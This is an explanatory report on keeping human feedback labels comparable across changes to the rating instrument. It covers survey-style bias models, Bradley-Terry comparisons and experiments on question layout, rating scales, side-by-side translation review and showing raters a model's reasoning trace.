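# Keeping human feedback datasets comparable when the rating instrument changes

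## What is a rating instrument, and when are two feedback datasets comparable?

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge what the models write. Some of these judgments are preference labels, where a rater reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. Others are safety labels, where a rater decides whether a prompt or an answer is harmful and often adds a category or a severity. Developers use the labels to train models, to build filters for dangerous requests, and to check whether a new model is better than the last one.

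A label depends on both the text being judged and the rating instrument, which consists of what else was on the screen, how the question was worded, which answers the form allowed and what guidance the rater had. The instrument keeps changing. A developer may redesign the page, or start to show raters a model's reasoning trace (the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers) or the reading of a probe (a small classifier that tests for some property in the model's internal activations). The old labels were expensive, so the developer would like to keep using them. It can do so if old and new labels measure the same quality in the same way, which can be true for one use of the labels but not another. For example, some changes would make new harm ratings incomparable with old ones but would not affect preference labels.

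### How developers collect labels and use them

Developers use most preference labels in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs by some criterion. If several people judged the same outputs, the developer merges their rankings, for example by majority vote. The developer then uses the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any output, including those nobody rated. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

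Rating forms vary a lot. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that has no midpoint, so the rater has to prefer one answer. The Anthropic team then discarded the strength of each preference and trained only on which answer won, a common practice. Many chat applications ask only for a thumbs up or down on a single answer. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it, so outsiders can rarely tell which instrument produced a label.

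Safety labels mostly train classifiers that screen prompts and answers. For the AIMS dataset, described in *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) showed raters prompts without a model's answers. For each prompt, the rater wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers later collapsed the four points into two. Other teams reuse labels years after they were collected. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a new safety classifier trained on WildGuardTrain, a labelled dataset from 2024, and its developers kept the labels for prompt safety, response safety and refusal unchanged.

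People also use labels to measure models over time. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, turns the votes into public rankings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records repeated changes to how it collects and counts those votes.

### The parts of the instrument

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labelling is a lot like filling in a web survey, and they borrow an account of how people answer questions from survey research. The respondent understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, forms a judgment, and fits the judgment to one of the available answers. Changing the instrument can affect any of these steps.

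Wording and instructions mostly affect how raters understand the question. What raters see affects the judgment itself, including the earlier conversation, a reasoning trace, a suggested label, and even the items that came just before (after a very hateful post, the next one may seem mild). Eckman and colleagues warn that labellers can trust a suggested label too much and fail to correct its errors, and that they can rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines. The answer format affects how raters report their judgment. If the form has no "tie" or "don't know" option, raters who are indifferent or don't know must still pick an answer. The next section covers experiments on how much such changes affect labels.

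Two recent projects both collected "preferences", but their instruments differed enough that a rater with the same opinions could easily answer differently on each. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared long research reports without seeing which model had written them. Each rater had to pick a winner, with no ties, and justify the choice in one to three sentences. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants used a five-point scale to say which answer they would rather receive themselves. The scale included "about the same", and explaining the choice was optional.

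*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which applies social-science measurement theory to AI evaluation, also counts scoring rules and aggregation as part of the instrument. This seems right, since those rules determine what reaches the reward model. In its experiments, *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a preference dataset in which about 26% of the labels are ties, and drops the ties from both training and testing. A forced-choice form would have recorded them as preferences for one response or the other.

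In practice, though, a developer that kept the raw answers can apply a new scoring rule to an old dataset but cannot find out what the raters would have thought in front of a different page. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) explains that statistical offices likewise reprocess old survey returns when only the processing changes.

### Raters, prompts and models change too

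A new batch of labels usually differs from the old one in ways unrelated to the instrument. Different people may have done the rating, users may have sent different prompts, or newer models may have written the answers. Any one of these differences can change the ratings by itself.

The models being rated nearly always change. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons between outputs of the model family they are currently training, because such data work better in RLHF. Labels collected with a new instrument therefore tend to be for answers that nobody rated with the old one.

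Prompts can change along with the instrument. In March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and in May it began counting those votes in its rankings. Voting in the middle of a chat is a new instrument, but these battles also include earlier conversation and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding, so comparing votes from before and after would mix the effects of the two changes. In Arena's video rankings, the raters changed instead. On Discord, people could vote on the results of prompts they hadn't written, but after the move to Arena's own site, only the person who wrote a prompt could vote on its results.

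MultiPref has a cleaner design. Each of its 10,461 pairs of answers has two labels from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers, so researchers can compare the two kinds of rater on the same pairs.

### True value, bias and error

Survey statisticians have a compact way to write all this down. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, who worked on redesigns of the Dutch and Australian national surveys, model an observed answer as

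$$y_{ik} = u_i + b_k + e_{ik}$$

In their setting, $y_{ik}$ is person $i$'s answer under survey procedure $k$. For feedback data, $i$ more naturally stands for the response being judged and $k$ for the instrument. Then $u_i$ is the true value, such as how harmful the response really is, $b_k$ is the instrument's systematic bias, and $e_{ik}$ is random error that averages to zero.

Averaging over many ratings removes the error but not the bias. When the instrument changes, the series jumps by $b_{new} - b_{old}$, a jump called the discontinuity. Suppose a model's answers have a true average harmfulness of 40 on a 100-point scale, the old instrument adds 5 and the new one subtracts 3. The reported average falls from 45 to 37, so the model appears to have become safer. Van den Brakel and colleagues point out that the bias stays invisible as long as the procedure stays the same. Measuring the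 jump doesn't reveal the bias either, because a drop of 8 points is equally consistent with an old bias of 8 and a new bias of zero.

Random error is large in human feedback, and it is easy to mistake for an effect of the instrument. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again on the same form, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. So if a developer had people re-rate old pairs on a new page and 68% of the winners held, that alone would be no sign that the page mattered. (With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly lie anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies.)

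The same caution applies to AIMS. Its prompts came from an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix, so each prompt has an old label and a new one, and the two match for 72% of prompts. Ferrao and colleagues measured how well their own raters agreed and got a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, this corresponds to two raters agreeing on roughly 78% of prompts. Most of the mismatch between old and new labels could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of the new procedure. The cause of the rest is unclear, because the labellers and the instrument changed together. The researchers also deliberately picked prompts on which a classifier was unsure, so the 72% is weak evidence about the rest of WildGuardMix.

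More worryingly, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that a true value $u_i$ always exists. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, they found a rater who had scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that some responses come from people with no opinion, and others from people who form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out on the page. In the second case, a new instrument changes the bias $b_k$ and also helps shape the value $u_i$, so the split between them no longer means much.

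PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, also provides evidence that rating errors don't average out to zero. When the same rater judged two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, though this figure is rough because it comes from only three pairs of prompts. Less consistent raters tended to be more lenient, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

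Ghafouri and colleagues think the model still works tolerably well where raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views, and use a form that doesn't distort them. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to meet these conditions. The model is much less reliable for questions like whether an answer about a politician is fair.

### Why comparisons behave differently from ratings

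A preference label records which of two answers came out ahead, and this protects it from some changes of instrument. The standard model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the chance that A beats B depend on the gap, as in RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

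When responses A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is preferred is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's score rises above B's. Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on these score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are single numbers. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this invariance to additive shifts.

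An invented example shows what follows. Under the old instrument answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 1.0. The new instrument could do several things to them:

| Effect of the new instrument | A | B | Gap | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Adds 1 to both | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Adds 1 to B only | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Doubles both scores | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

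Adding 1 to both answers' scores doesn't affect the comparisons, because the shift cancels. If raters had scored the answers one at a time, it would have raised the average by one point, and later averages would no longer have been comparable with earlier ones.

Adding 1 to B alone can reverse the label. Suppose B contains a table that the old page showed as a mess of symbols and the new page displays properly. Most raters now prefer B, although their standards haven't changed. The damage comes from a shift that depends on some feature of the response. Pooling the old and new labels makes it worse, and this is easy to miss. With equal numbers of each, A wins 50% of the time, and the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good.

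Doubling the scores keeps the order, so it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which answer is better. But it changes the size of the gap, and a reward model trained on an even mix of data from the two instruments learns a gap of about 0.74, which is right for neither.

Safety labels aren't protected in the same way. A rater who marks a response as safe or unsafe is comparing it with a line between the two, and a uniform shift moves every borderline item across that line. Existing datasets seem to differ in a similar way. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a middle category, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team scored its largest version on several public datasets by F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards catching harmful items without raising false alarms. On Aegis, strict mode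 scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. On ToxicChat, loose mode did better, with 82.8 against 68.9 for strict, and OpenAI's moderation dataset gave a similar result. The datasets contain different prompts, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure an instrument effect, but the natural reading is that their makers drew the line in different places. If so, a developer who pooled the datasets as they stand would be training on contradictory rules.

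When a shift depends on a known feature, a developer can try to estimate and remove it. Arena found that voters in its mid-chat battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. It added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit to keep the biases out of the model scores. A single term for "collected with the new instrument", added to both answers' scores, would have cancelled out. Uniform shifts therefore don't affect comparisons, but comparisons alone can't reveal them either.

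### Validity and comparability

In an earlier correction on the same leaderboard, LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the rankings at the time, added terms for an answer's length and for its headers, bold text and lists, in order to separate a model's strength from its style. But some people may prefer a well-organised answer because it is easier to use. Voting data cannot settle whether formatting is a bias to remove or part of what the vote is supposed to capture. That depends on the construct, meaning the quality the labels are meant to measure.

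A label is valid if it measures its construct, the quality it is meant to capture. Two sets of labels are comparable if they measure that construct in the same way. Labels can have either property without the other. Two sets that reward padding equally are comparable, but both are poor measures of helpfulness. Two careful harm scales can each be valid even though a 3 on one means the same as a 4 on the other. In the survey model, a constant bias harms validity but leaves comparisons over time intact. A developer that fixes a bad instrument will therefore often gain validity but lose comparability with its earlier labels.

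Wallach and colleagues recommend arguing about the concept separately from the instrument: first say what "demeaning text" is, then ask whether the guidelines and scoring rules capture it. They list several kinds of evidence for validity, including whether the labels look reasonable, whether they cover the whole concept and whether they predict what they should. They also insist on checking again whenever an instrument moves to a new context. Keeping a page unchanged is therefore no guarantee. If raters once took "helpful" to mean informative and a later group takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the labels have drifted apart on an identical form. Ghafouri and colleagues add that repeat ratings won't expose this, since each rater can be perfectly consistent about a different thing. (Formal tests for it exist and come later.)

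### What the raters are there to do

What counts as the same measurement also depends on why anyone is asking these people in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and who screened rater applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Under this model, two datasets are comparable if both reproduce what the designers would have decided. The designers can label a sample themselves, check both datasets against it, and overrule old labels they think are wrong. By this standard, labels from two rounds are not comparable if company policy changed in between, even if the rating page stayed the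 same.

Under the evidence model, raters report on something the designers don't control. It may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A new aid that helps raters judge the dose more accurately doesn't change that fact, so the new labels are stronger evidence about the same thing than the old ones, and a developer could reasonably pool them with different weights. Raters may instead be reporting on what a community believes, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. The aim is then to measure the spread of opinion, and two datasets match if they recover the same spread from the same population. An aid that the community doesn't have could easily distort this measurement, even if it makes each rater better informed.

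Under the authority model, raters make decisions. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions bind because its members represent the public and because the developer has agreed to be bound. Whether two datasets are comparable then depends on who voted and what they voted on. A panel answering "Is this offensive?" is making a different decision from one answering "Is this offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it?" Statistically converting old votes into what the panel would probably have said on the new form replaces a decision with an estimate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the decision had authority.

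Coyne regards a mix of authority and extension as flatly inconsistent, and usually says the same of a mix of extension and evidence. This matters for pooling datasets even when the rating screens look alike. In a 2022 Anthropic project, which Coyne classes under the evidence model, the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Merging those labels with labels from the InstructGPT project would combine answers to two different questions. Raters often could not have said which question they were answering. InstructGPT's instructions asked them to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that this leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. A single old dataset may therefore already contain labels based on all three.

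## How far do labels move when the interface or the question changes?

The cleanest test is to assign raters to groups at random, give every group the same items, and change only the interface or the question. Very few researchers have done this for feedback data. In most of the studies below, something else also changed, such as the year or the raters, and several studies use tweets, translations or a simple game instead of chatbot answers. They still give a rough idea of how far labels move.

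### How many items count as harmful

In the best-controlled experiment, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 American crowdworkers labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Each person used one of five randomly assigned versions of the task. The versions had the same definitions and examples and differed only in how they arranged the two questions. Every tweet got three labels in each version.

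| Arrangement of the two questions | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick what applies | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

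The share of tweets labeled offensive varies by 7.4 percentage points and the share labeled hate speech by 6.7. A developer who switched from the single screen to separate passes, with hate speech first, would see the share labeled hate speech rise by a quarter on the same tweets. The single screen may produce low numbers because raters feel finished once they have ticked one box. Kern and colleagues suspect that most teams use the single screen because it needs the fewest clicks.

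Question order also mattered, but the size of its effect is hard to predict, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a published estimate. Kern and colleagues describe a similar 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which 46.6% of tweets counted as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, a gap of 7.3 points. In the nearest equivalent from the 2023 experiment (the second and third rows of the table), the gap was only 1.4 points.

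The labels on individual tweets look less stable than the shares. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each version and compared versions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. But each majority came from only three people, and two panels of three would disagree on many tweets even if they used the same version. Without an estimate of that disagreement, we can't tell how much the layout adds.

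The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each version's labels, using BERT, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots, and tested every classifier on held-out tweets from all five versions. The classifiers did not do best on labels from their own version, though they should have if the versions measured different things. On a test set that combined all versions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases) ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech, depending on the training version. The classifiers also agreed with one another much more than the labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84 between their hate speech predictions, so training seems to have averaged away much of the disagreement.

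Scores depended more on which version supplied the test labels than on which supplied the training labels. Hate speech classifiers, for instance, scored best against labels from the single screen, whichever version they were trained on. The results suggest that pooling such labels for training does little harm, but that comparing label shares or test scores across the change is risky. A larger model trained on more data could still learn quirks of a version that BERT did not learn.

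### The same judgment on a different scale

Developers also change the range of numbers that raters can use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. Every rater used all three scales and could give fractions, so only the range differed. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another.

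Agreement between the average student and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best choice overall, but the differences are small, and the dip at 0–10 may come from a few people. Agreement among the six women was similar on every scale (0.92 to 0.93). Among the six men, it fell from 0.90 on 0–5 to 0.84 on 0–10, and their agreement with the models fell by 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the women. The ranking of the scales also varied by type of item, and for chatbot answers, students and models agreed best on 0–10.

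To compare old and new labels, it is more useful to know whether the same rater gives the same score once the scales are converted to a common range. Li and colleagues report this only for the models. After conversion, a model's scores on different scales matched closely for toxicity and moral choices, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. For chatbot answers the average was 0.74, and for the weakest model, Mistral 7B, it was 0.48. Some of the gap is probably random, because the models ran at a setting where their answers vary between runs. Even so, dividing old 0–10 ratings of chatbot answers by two and mixing them with new 0–5 ratings looks unsafe when the rater is a model. How closely people's scores would match after the same conversion is an open question.

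### Which answer wins

Comparisons should be more stable than ratings, since a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. But they can still shift if the new instrument changes what people compare, as experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) show. The researchers first taught raters the scoring rules of a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point per move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. The raters then compared pairs of short paths. Because everyone had learned the same rules, the researchers knew what the raters were supposed to value, which a developer almost never knows about chatbot answers.

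Raters can apply those rules in at least two ways. They can add up the points each path earned (partial return), or they can judge how far each path fell short of the best possible play (regret). Either number can serve as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section, with a minus sign for regret, but the two can give very different results.

Suppose path A goes three squares away from the goal and picks up a coin, while path B goes three squares towards the goal. A earns −2 points and B earns −3, so the formula predicts that a rater who adds up points will pick A 73% of the time. But A leaves the player three extra squares to cover, so it has a regret of 5 and B has none. If the same rater, with the same values, judges by good play instead, they will pick A less than 1% of the time.

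Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of pushing raters towards one rule or the other.

The first was to display the number itself. One group of about 40 people saw each path's partial return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the raters to use the figure, but their choices moved towards whichever quantity they saw, and both shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Reward functions learned from these labels also led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the control group's labels, if the learning method assumed that raters choose by the quantity displayed.

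The second was training, with ten people per group. Teaching raters to calculate either partial return or regret shifted their choices significantly. Raters taught partial return followed the rule, but their labels became less useful, because the reward function learned from them did comparatively poorly. When people trained on one game and then judged paths in a different one, the partial return training carried over but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained raters already followed regret fairly closely.

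Rewording the question had the least effect. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved nine people's choices towards partial return (p < 0.05), an effect the researchers call relatively small. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to move choices towards regret but had no significant effect. The researchers then added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, which separates good decisions from good luck. With the tunnels in place, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make raters consider the expected final score, including any luck so far. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it moved choices significantly towards regret.

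Small changes of wording can therefore change preference labels, sometimes in a direction the designer didn't intend. However, the tests compare individual judgments, and only nine or ten people gave judgments under each wording, so one or two unusual raters could affect the results a lot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the two rules differ mainly for sequences of decisions, and they expect the problem to matter more for models that act over many steps than for single chatbot replies.

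### One answer at a time or two

A translation study comes closer to a real change of rating page. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three set-ups. In the first, professional translators saw one translation and marked its errors by type and severity. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, or that they were about the same. The data covered 377 Chinese-to-English passages and 104 English-to-German ones, but the researchers later dropped many of the Chinese passages because one translator marked far more errors than the rest. The same three people judged each translation in every set-up.

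The order of the translation systems hardly changed with the rating method. Song and colleagues compared ten pairs of systems, each chosen because the two were close in quality, and in nine pairs the same system came out ahead whichever method was used. In the tenth, one system was significantly ahead under both error-marking set-ups, while the other was ahead under the simple choice, but not significantly.

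Judgments of single passages moved much more. The first and third set-ups gave the same result (one translation better, or a tie) for only about 55% of passages, and the two error-marking set-ups did so for about 63%. Again, some of this is noise that would appear if the translators repeated the task on an identical page. But ties also became more common, rising from 7% of Chinese passages with one translation on screen to 17% with two and 19% with the simple choice. This is probably because translators who saw both translations together less often gave different scores to equally flawed ones by accident. When both translations contained the same mistake, translators from Chinese marked it in both only 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% if they saw them together.

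The new interface also changed which errors people found. Translators working from Chinese marked serious accuracy errors more often when they had a second version to compare, and many of these errors had gone unmarked in the first interface. The German data show no such change.

Song and colleagues say that rating translations side by side doesn't change the absolute evaluation of a system, but their evidence is thin. One system, a version of GPT-4, appeared in two different pairs and got nearly the same score in both (−0.29 and −0.31, where lower is better). This shows that its score didn't depend much on its partner, but not that scores stay the same when a team moves from one translation per screen to two. The weakest German system went from 0.63 to 0.87. The researchers also standardised scores to cancel differences between strict and lenient translators, which would probably hide a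 general increase in strictness as well. The translators did the first set-up in 2023 and the other two in 2024, so more experience could explain part of any change.

Language models that rate translations respond to the same change differently from people. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), showing a model two translations at once mostly improved its ranking of them, but the models marked fewer errors. Gemini 3 Flash found 33% of the errors in the reference annotations instead of 39%, though a larger share of those it marked were right. Swapping the order of the two translations made no significant difference. A developer who tests a new rating page on models because they are cheaper could therefore misjudge how it affects human raters.

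### Old items on a new page

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had people re-judge 1,000 items from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, published in 2022. They used a very different interface, which blurred all the text so that raters had to move the mouse over it to read. The 300 raters followed instructions adapted from the originals. Each rater judged ten items, and three raters judged each item.

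The researchers report that their raters "align 59% of the time" and compare this with the 63% agreement that the Anthropic team had reported with its own annotators. The wording is ambiguous, but the 59% most likely refers to agreement with the original labels, because the new raters had an alpha of 0.25 among themselves, which for a choice between two answers means agreeing on about 63% of pairs.

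If that reading is right, the new raters agreed with the old labels almost as often as they agreed with each other. The difference is about four percentage points, which includes the combined effect of the new page, the new raters and the three years that had passed, and some of it could be chance. This gives some support for keeping old preference labels. But raters using the same page agree so little that if a new page changed the verdict on a few specific kinds of answer, the change would be hard to spot in the overall figure.

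The mouse data suggest how such an effect might arise. Raters often decided before they reached the end. They skipped more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose, and the skipped words were mostly near the end. A page that made the end of an answer easier or harder to see could therefore change which answer raters choose when the important sentence comes last. De Langis and colleagues did not test this. Some participants in their pilot also complained that the mouse slowed their reading, so people may skip less on an ordinary page.

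### Asking for an opinion instead of a rubric

The translators worked from a fixed list of errors, whereas raters for Meta's Community Alignment dataset saw four answers to each prompt and chose the one they personally preferred. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers didn't try a second set of instructions on the same items, so they didn't measure how asking for personal preferences affects the labels.

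Changing the question can change what the labels mean. When two translators disagree about whether a sentence contains an error, at least one of them is probably wrong, but two people can prefer different advice and both be right. Low agreement about preferences is therefore a poor measure of label quality, and replacing ten opinions with the majority discards some of the information the researchers wanted. This is why at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, while the Helpful-Harmless data have one rater per prompt.

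The choice of raters also affects the result. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues offered four answers to each everyday prompt, including the default answer from Meta's Llama model. Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The languages also differed, so the gap doesn't reflect taste alone. But a developer who pooled ratings from before and after expanding into new countries could easily mistake a change in raters for an effect of the interface.

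Labels also depend on which answers the rater can choose from. Zhang and colleagues used the same rater throughout, a GPT-4o model that always chose according to a given value, such as tradition, and changed only how they generated the candidate answers. When they sampled the candidates independently, which is the usual method, models trained on the choices beat the original model on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. When they asked one model for four answers with diverse values, the trained models won roughly 70–90% of the time. Independent sampling rarely produced a traditional answer, so the rater seldom had one to choose. Models trained on two preference datasets from identical raters can therefore learn different things if certain kinds of answers were missing from the candidates in one dataset.

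### What moved and what stayed

| Change | Averages | Winners and rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging two safety questions | Shares moved by up to 7 points | Majority labels differed; trained classifiers mostly agreed |
| Changing the number range | Unknown for people; model scores moved on open-ended items | Not reported |
| Displaying a score for each option | Not applicable | Winners moved |
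| Training raters in a rule | Not applicable | Winners moved, except for regret in a new game |
| Rewording a preference question | Not applicable | Winners moved in two of four attempts, once towards the wrong target |
| Two translations on screen instead of one | Ties and some error types moved; overall strictness unclear | Many single passages changed; nine of ten system pairs kept their order |
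| Pairing a system with a different rival | One system's score stayed about the same | Not reported |
| Blurred text that raters uncover by mouse | Not applicable | Little change overall |

Rankings of whole systems seem the safest results to compare across a change, though only the translation study tests this directly. They hold up because each system's score averages over many passages, so random changes mostly cancel. Averaging would not protect the rankings if the new rating page favoured a feature that one system's output has more of, such as tables or long answers. Individual labels don't benefit from averaging, and the share of items labelled harmful can change even when raters' standards have not.

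### Labels made up on the spot

As the previous section explained, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings have no opinion behind them and that people construct others on the spot. This is a reason to expect labels to move when the interface or the question changes.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated an identical exchange on separate occasions and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real opinion, such as ratings of a greeting, and that 14 were constructed preferences. In one case, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear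 reactor and 0 to the same request worded differently.

Two of the paper's headline figures for removing inconsistent raters need qualifying. It reports that 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flip and that average ratings shift by over 13 points. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or between six and seven points. The flips come from simulated panels of five raters. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the consistent half, but 11 also flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. With panels this small, some borderline prompts will flip regardless of which raters are chosen.

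The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at how much a person's scores varied among different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to that person's scores overall. They did not use repeated ratings of the same item. Someone who carefully separates innocent questions about self-harm from dangerous ones could therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates the whole theme as very harmful would look consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

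None of this involved a change of instrument, but the argument implies some predictions about one. Labels from raters with no opinion should be noisy on any form. They would pull every answer's win rate towards 50%, but wouldn't cause a jump when the form changed unless the new form let these raters decline to choose. (Ghafouri and colleagues point out that adding a "don't know" option to ordinary surveys changes the results dramatically.) Constructed preferences should follow whatever the new form makes prominent, and labels on contested items should move more than labels on clear ones.

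The experiments above fit the second prediction only loosely. Labels for hate speech, the harder category, agreed less across versions of the tweet task than labels for offensive language, and the model raters were less consistent across scales on open-ended answers. But the overall shares of hate speech and offensive language moved by similar amounts. The game experiments also suggest that some labels move because people apply the same values in a new way. Those raters had learned exactly what each coin and move was worth, and their choices still changed with the display and the question. Movement alone therefore doesn't show that raters had no prior preference.

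Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label with no information in it needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular framing. This is their reply to the idea that a better statistical model could account for all of these effects, for example by giving each rater their own noise level. A developer who is changing the page can discard the uninformative labels, but those that depend on the old framing may still be good evidence about how people judge on the old page.

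Telling them apart requires repeat ratings under the old instrument, which are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000.

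## Do raters judge differently when they can see a model's reasoning?

Showing raters a model's reasoning trace is a bigger change than rearranging two questions, because it gives them new material to read. They may catch more errors, since a rater who can't tell whether a final figure is right could still notice that the model multiplied wrongly three lines earlier. But they may also accept answers they would otherwise have doubted, because a trace is long and fluent and looks like careful work.

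Both could happen at once, on different answers, so average accuracy is hard to interpret without separate results for when the model was right and when it was wrong. In most of the experiments below, people solve a problem or judge whether an answer is correct, and in many they report how much they trust the model. None measures which of two answers people prefer, so the evidence on preference labels is indirect.

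### Do people catch more errors?

One large study found that seeing a chatbot's reasoning did not make people more accurate. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people in the United States answer ten questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The chatbot that helped them got only five of the ten right. Before the study, the researchers had registered a prediction that any view of the reasoning would raise scores.

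| What people saw | Questions right (of 10) | Their own estimate | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace, then the answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary of the trace with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

People who saw the full trace did clearly worse (p < 0.001), but the trace may not be the reason. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, because GPT-5, which the other groups used, provides only summaries of its reasoning. They also had to press a button to see the final answer, so some may have worked from the trace alone. The other two groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5 and saw its answer directly. Adding the summary raised trust but left scores almost unchanged.

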